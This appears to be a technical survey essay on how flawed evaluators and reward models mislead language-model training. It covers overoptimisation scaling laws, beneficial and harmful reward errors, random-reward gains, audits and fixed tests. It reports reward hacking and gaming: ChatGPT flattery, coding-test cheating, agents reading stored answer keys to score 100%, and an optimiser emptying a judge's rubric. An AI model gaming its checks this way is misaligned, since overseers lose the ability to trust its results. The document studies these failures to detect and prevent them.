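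After the GPT-4o case, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, let some users try new models early, and block a release over behavioural problems even when its metrics were good. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* points out that OpenAI did not promise to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward. The post mortem also objects that a test for sycophancy would not catch other faults, and calls for tests of everything in the Model Spec. The goblin case suggests that even these tests would leave gaps, since few people would have thought to test for goblins.

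Zhao and colleagues propose a safeguard that doesn't require predicting the fault. While the model trains with one system prompt, a penalty discourages it from changing the answers it gives without a system prompt. In the goblin tests that used the "helpful assistant" prompt for training, the penalty reduced goblin mentions under other prompts from 39% to 4.5% for Qwen and from 51% to 6% for Llama, without reducing them under the training prompt. In the coding experiment, it cut cheating to at most 0.2% with every prompt. The model solved 44% of problems with the training prompt, compared with 45% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 38% before training, though the margins of error were several points wide.

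Such a penalty might have confined the talk of goblins to the Nerdy personality. It is less suited to the problem with the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI wanted that update to change ChatGPT's default behaviour.

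## How much oversight each method keeps, and which errors get through

In both ChatGPT episodes, people who used the model noticed faults that OpenAI's measurements had missed. The table compares ChatGPT with the seven other cases.

| Case | Who sets the standard | Who judges each instance | What checks the evaluator | What changes | Error observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language bonuses in games | Designer of the task's reward | Small network or language model | The task's own reward | Reward | Pay for partly following an instruction |
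| Moral classifiers | Researchers and paid annotators | Classifier | Students' labels | Reward or action choice | Missed wrongs that depend on the scene |
| NetHack preferences | Researchers, in a prompt | Language model for a sample, reward model for the rest | Game score, researchers watching | Reward | Faked meeting with the oracle |
| Reward code | A person, in a description and a metric | Program | The metric | Reward | Penalty that shrinks as the fault grows |
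| Written principles | Researchers | Feedback model for a sample, reward model for the rest | Crowdworkers | Reward | Preachy or harsh answers |
| Rubrics | Language model or doctors | Judge | Panel of other models | Reward | Credit for unmet criteria, padded answers |
| Factual questions | Researchers | Judge | Answer key | Reward | Refusal to name former capitals |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | Users' ratings and other signals | Evaluations, A/B tests, staff | Reward | Flattery, stray goblins |

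People set the standard in nearly every case except rubrics, which a language model often wrote as well as applied. The cases differ more in how they check the evaluator, and a check is most useful when it is independent of the reward. The answer key for factual questions was independent, and so were the students' labels in the text games, where an oracle could also replace the classifier to separate the classifier's mistakes from the agent's. But Eureka used the same metric to select reward functions and to evaluate them, and OpenAI's A/B tests measured much the same approval as its thumbs-up reward. Without an independent check, someone has to examine the agent's behaviour directly, as Klissarov and colleagues did in NetHack.

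### Why errors grow as training continues

The harder an agent trains against an evaluator, the more the evaluator's mistakes matter. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from 90,000 of those comparisons. The researchers then trained a chat model against one of the smaller models and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

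They expressed the amount of training as the *KL divergence* from the starting model, which is the average of

log(π(y) / π₀(y))

over the answers y that the trained model writes. Here π(y) is the trained model's probability of writing y and π₀(y) is the starting model's. If every answer it writes has become ten times as likely as before, the divergence is log 10, or 2.3. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

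R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors eat into it. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the curve looks like this:

| KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 64 | 8.0 | 1.35 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |

The gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), which is 4.5 here. Beyond that point, the small reward model's score keeps rising while the answers get worse. A larger reward model has almost the same α but a smaller β. Lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a divergence of 20 to 106 and raises the best gold score from 1.79 to 3.1. A modest improvement in the evaluator can therefore allow much more useful training.

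Random error alone would not produce this curve. Suppose the small model's score is the gold score plus independent noise, both with bell-shaped distributions. Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of score then brings, on average, a gold gain of

(variance of the gold score) / (variance of the gold score + variance of the noise)

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent improvement is real. This effect alone never makes the gold score fall. They attribute the observed fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, and the reward model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

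Collecting fresh labels during training should help, as it did when Christiano and colleagues kept asking people for comparisons in Pong. If each new reward model restarts the curve with the same constants, splitting d into k equal rounds adds βd log k to the final score. In the example, one round to d = 8 gives a final score of 1.35, while two rounds of d = 4 give 3.56. Gao and colleagues derived this gain from their formula and did not test it.

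Later work mostly supports the shape of the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. In those methods, correcting for length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies a simpler form of optimisation, in which a program generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Under certain conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger, so if it rises and then starts to fall, stronger selection won't raise it again.

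Gao and colleagues could not say precisely how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. They varied M from 600 to 300,000, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. Over that range, log M only doubles, from 6.4 to 12.6, so 500 times as much data justifies about twice as much drift.

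For Aouad and colleagues' smallest reward model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak score and log M explained 99.0%, so the two fit almost equally well. Growth proportional to M explained only 57%. They selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a chat model, so the practical advice about drift is untested in that setting, where it matters most.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) replaces the square-root approximation for the best possible gain with an exact expression. But its analysis of imperfect reward models assumes that their errors average out and leaves systematic bias to future work. This is a large omission, because systematic errors caused most of the damage in the eight cases.

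### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

Some wrong scores barely affect training, and a few speed it up. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) sort these errors by how much they speed up or slow improvement in true quality, in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*.

| Error | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| High score for a bad answer | Harmful, can lead to reward hacking |
| Middling score for a bad answer that the model writes more often than the best one | Harmful, can stall training |
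| Wrong score that is still below the model's current average | Harmless, unless the answer is the best one |
| Wrong score for an answer that the model almost never writes | Harmless |
| Low score for a mediocre answer that the model writes more often than the best one | Helpful |

The last row is the surprising one. In the simplest version of their model, training pushes an answer up at a rate of

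(probability of the answer) × (its reward − the current average reward)

A mediocre answer can therefore grow faster than an excellent one just because it is more common. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all other answers have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. The push on the best answer is 0.01 × 1.62, or about 0.016, and the push on the mediocre one is 0.20 × 1.42, or 0.284, more than 17 times as large. Soon the model gives the mediocre answer almost every time. The average reward is then close to 0.8, so neither answer gets much of a push, and training stalls.

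If the evaluator wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the average falls to −0.98. The best answer now gets a push of 0.020, the mediocre one gets a slightly negative push, and the model moves directly toward the best answer. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best answer is rare enough initially. The proof assumes the answers are unrelated. When a mediocre answer resembles the best one, learning it doesn't necessarily delay learning the best one.

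The third row of the table helps explain why false acceptances tend to do more harm than false rejections. An answer that is scored too low attracts no probability. Gupta and Joshi describe a coding experiment in which evaluators had the same J of 0.3 but different kinds of error. The model scored 16.0 when false rejections dominated and 14.6 when false acceptances did, compared with 20.8 without errors. The exception for the best answer is important, though, because a factual question may have only one right answer.

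The fourth row holds only for a limited amount of training. The proof requires a wrongly scored answer's initial probability to be below a threshold that shrinks exponentially as training goes on. In the rubric experiments, for example, self-praise looked harmless until late in training.

Whether a model exploits a trick also depends on how much reward the trick earns. In a test by Egashira and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, a grader that wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python" cut accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. The model did not exploit a trick that worked only half the time.

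To test the classification on language models, Shang and colleagues trained four small language models against 13 reward models each, using another reward model's scores as the ground truth. Developers usually rate a reward model by how often it ranks pairs of answers correctly. Ignoring the probably harmless mistakes usually made this measure better at predicting the results of training. But the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so a reward model's accuracy is still a poor guide to the chat model it will produce.

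Shang and colleagues also tested partial credit, using prompts with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. When one constraint was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward taught both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. In some cases, partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed. Rubrics give partial credit by design, so a model trained with one may also learn only the easier criteria, although they did not test rubrics.

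### Improvement under random rewards

Random rewards can raise a model's score, even though an evaluator that tosses a coin has J = 0 and an agent should learn nothing from it. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its score on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. In the paper's first version, they also report gains of 24.1 points from rewarding incorrect answers and 13.8 from rewarding the format alone. Llama and OLMo models improved little under random rewards or got worse.

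Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which limits how much one GRPO update can change the model. They argue that clipping favours behaviour the model already tends to produce. For this Qwen model, that includes reasoning in the style of computer code, which happens to help with maths.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) suggests that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama. On new problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training on spurious rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

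Part of the gain may also come from a low starting score. *Reasoning or Memorization?* notes a mismatch between training and testing that probably understated the base model's accuracy. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat the gains from a few worked examples in the prompt, which require no training.

Memorised tests cannot fully explain the gains from random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems and two versions of the same OLMo model, one from the end of general pretraining and one from slightly later, when the training data was more focused on tasks. Both versions trained on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the later version had written the answers, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. Mao and colleagues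 conclude that training with random rewards can bring out abilities that a model already has but rarely uses.

The results behind these averages are very uneven. With answers written by the earlier version, the later one gained an average of 4.5 points over 16 runs, or 72 points in total, and 66.5 of those came from a single run that rose from 13.5% to 80%. Nobody could have identified that run without an answer key, so random rewards cannot replace an evaluator.

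The explanations are still disputed. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reviews conflicting results, including experiments in which random rewards did not reliably help. A rising test score doesn't show that the evaluator judged well, because the same model might have improved with random rewards. Gupta and Joshi recommend including random rewards as a baseline and testing more than one model family. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen.

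### More human involvement and fewer errors

Human feedback can also contain systematic errors, so adding more of it may not correct those of a language model. In *Zero-Shot LLMs in Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Nazir and Banerjee (2025) trained agents to drive on a simulated highway with feedback from balanced, aggressive or overcautious trainers. The average reward per episode was 28.5 with unbiased feedback and 7.0 with overcautious feedback. They also used a language model to flag biased feedback so that the program could correct it, and they report that their language-model methods matched unbiased feedback.

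This study simulated its human trainers with programs that followed fixed rules, so it shows what a consistent bias can do, but not how often real trainers have one. The flagging also relies on the language model to judge the right balance between speed and safety. If a passenger really wants a cautious driver, correcting the feedback introduces an error.

Ratings from real people can also mislead, as ChatGPT's flattery showed. People were more useful for checking than for supplying reward, but the cases differ so much that comparing them gives only weak evidence.

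It may therefore be better to let a model judge most cases and send a few to people. In an invented example, a model judges 1,000 answers and gets 150 wrong, and 100 of those errors are among the 200 verdicts it is least sure of. A model's label costs 1 unit and a person's costs 10, roughly the ratio Lee and colleagues estimated. Assume for simplicity that people are always right.

| Who labels | Cost | Errors left |
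|---|---|---|
| Model only | 1,000 | 150 |
| Model, with people rechecking 200 at random | 3,000 | 120 |
| Model, with people rechecking the 200 least certain | 3,000 | 50 |
| People only | 10,000 | 0 |

The choice of which cases get an outside check matters a great deal, and some experiments support this. Gupta and Joshi describe models that trained on their own majority answers, which can end in collapse. Outside labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. In another system, a small model rechecked only the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. This raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% slower. Because a model did the rechecking, these results are little guide to how much a person would slow training or which errors they would catch.

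The 50 errors left in the example are the ones the model made with confidence. If they follow a pattern, they are the kind that training spreads.

Researchers can also use a small human sample to calibrate a model that labels the rest. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a code-quality benchmark for which senior engineers scored 15 folders of code. The team tuned a model until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, on a five-point scale, then used it to score the other 39 folders. The engineers never scored those 39, so the model's accuracy on them is unknown. Wahi admits that this puts a language model in the position the paper warns against.

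### Audits by kind of case

Yue and Vance recommend auditing verdicts by kind of question, which catches errors concentrated in one kind. A random spot check often misses these errors. If a developer had rechecked a random 5% of the 750 verdicts in their experiment, the sample would have missed all twelve decisive ones more than half the time (0.95¹² = 0.54).

Grouping cases by difficulty is also useful. One evaluator in Gupta and Joshi's survey rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter. A model trained with this evaluator would often get no credit for solving the problems it most needs to learn.

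An audit misses any category that nobody thought to separate, such as the former capitals hidden among ordinary ones. It can also go out of date. In the same survey, an evaluator correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. That comparison did not involve reinforcement learning, but the rubric experiments showed a similar decline during training. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring both kinds of error on the agent's own answers at the start and end of training.

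### Fixed programmatic tests beside a judge

A program that checks a few plain facts can catch failures that a judge or a score misses. Wahi's evidence comes from systems that repeatedly rewrite a language model's instructions to raise its score, which is not reinforcement learning but puts similar pressure on the evaluator.

In one case, an optimiser replaced a judge's entire rubric for rating code from 1 to 5 with a placeholder. The judge then wrote text without ratings, and the software silently filled in a 3 every time. Because 3 was close to the average human rating, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the empty rubric as an improvement. A simple check that the output contained ratings would have prevented this.

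Wahi's remedy is to have a failed fixed test always overrule the judge's approval. The system also includes "canary" cases that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score is evidence of cheating. In an earlier version, agents scored 100% by reading stored answer keys, when their true success rate was 68%.

But programs make their own systematic errors. One of Wahi's tests compared the text a system had extracted from a contract with the passage a reviewer had marked, and passed the text only if the shared words made up at least half of all the words that appeared in either. If the reviewer marked 20 words and the system returned only the 9 that mattered, the overlap was 9/20, or 45%, so a correct answer failed.

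Wrong reference labels are worse, because a fixed test enforces them without any check. When a fault in Wahi's software reversed some reviewers' decisions, the optimiser deleted correct rules to match the reversed labels. Tests can also be too easy to pass. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, in which, for 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. No fixed test can measure whether advice is wise or an apology is sincere.

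### A limit on drift from the starting model

The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, called a KL penalty, guards against answers unlike anything in the evaluator's training data, which the evaluator is least equipped to score. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), training with only a bonus for varied answers led to over-optimisation, while training with a KL penalty at the same learning rate stayed stable.

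Gao and colleagues found less benefit from the penalty, which worked like early stopping in their experiments. It kept the model from going too far, but at any given distance the gold score was no better than without it. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. The safe distance also differs between models. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* reports severe over-optimisation in one model at a distance that did not make two others collapse immediately.

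A drift limit also misses damage that is large but narrow. Suppose a model refuses a certain kind of question 5% of the time before training and always refuses it afterwards, with the same wording. The divergence on those questions is log(1/0.05), or 3.0. If they make up 11 of every 750 questions and nothing else changes, the average divergence over all questions is only 0.04, far below the peak of 20 in the earlier example. Yue and Vance's models lost the former capitals even though a penalty of this kind applied throughout training.
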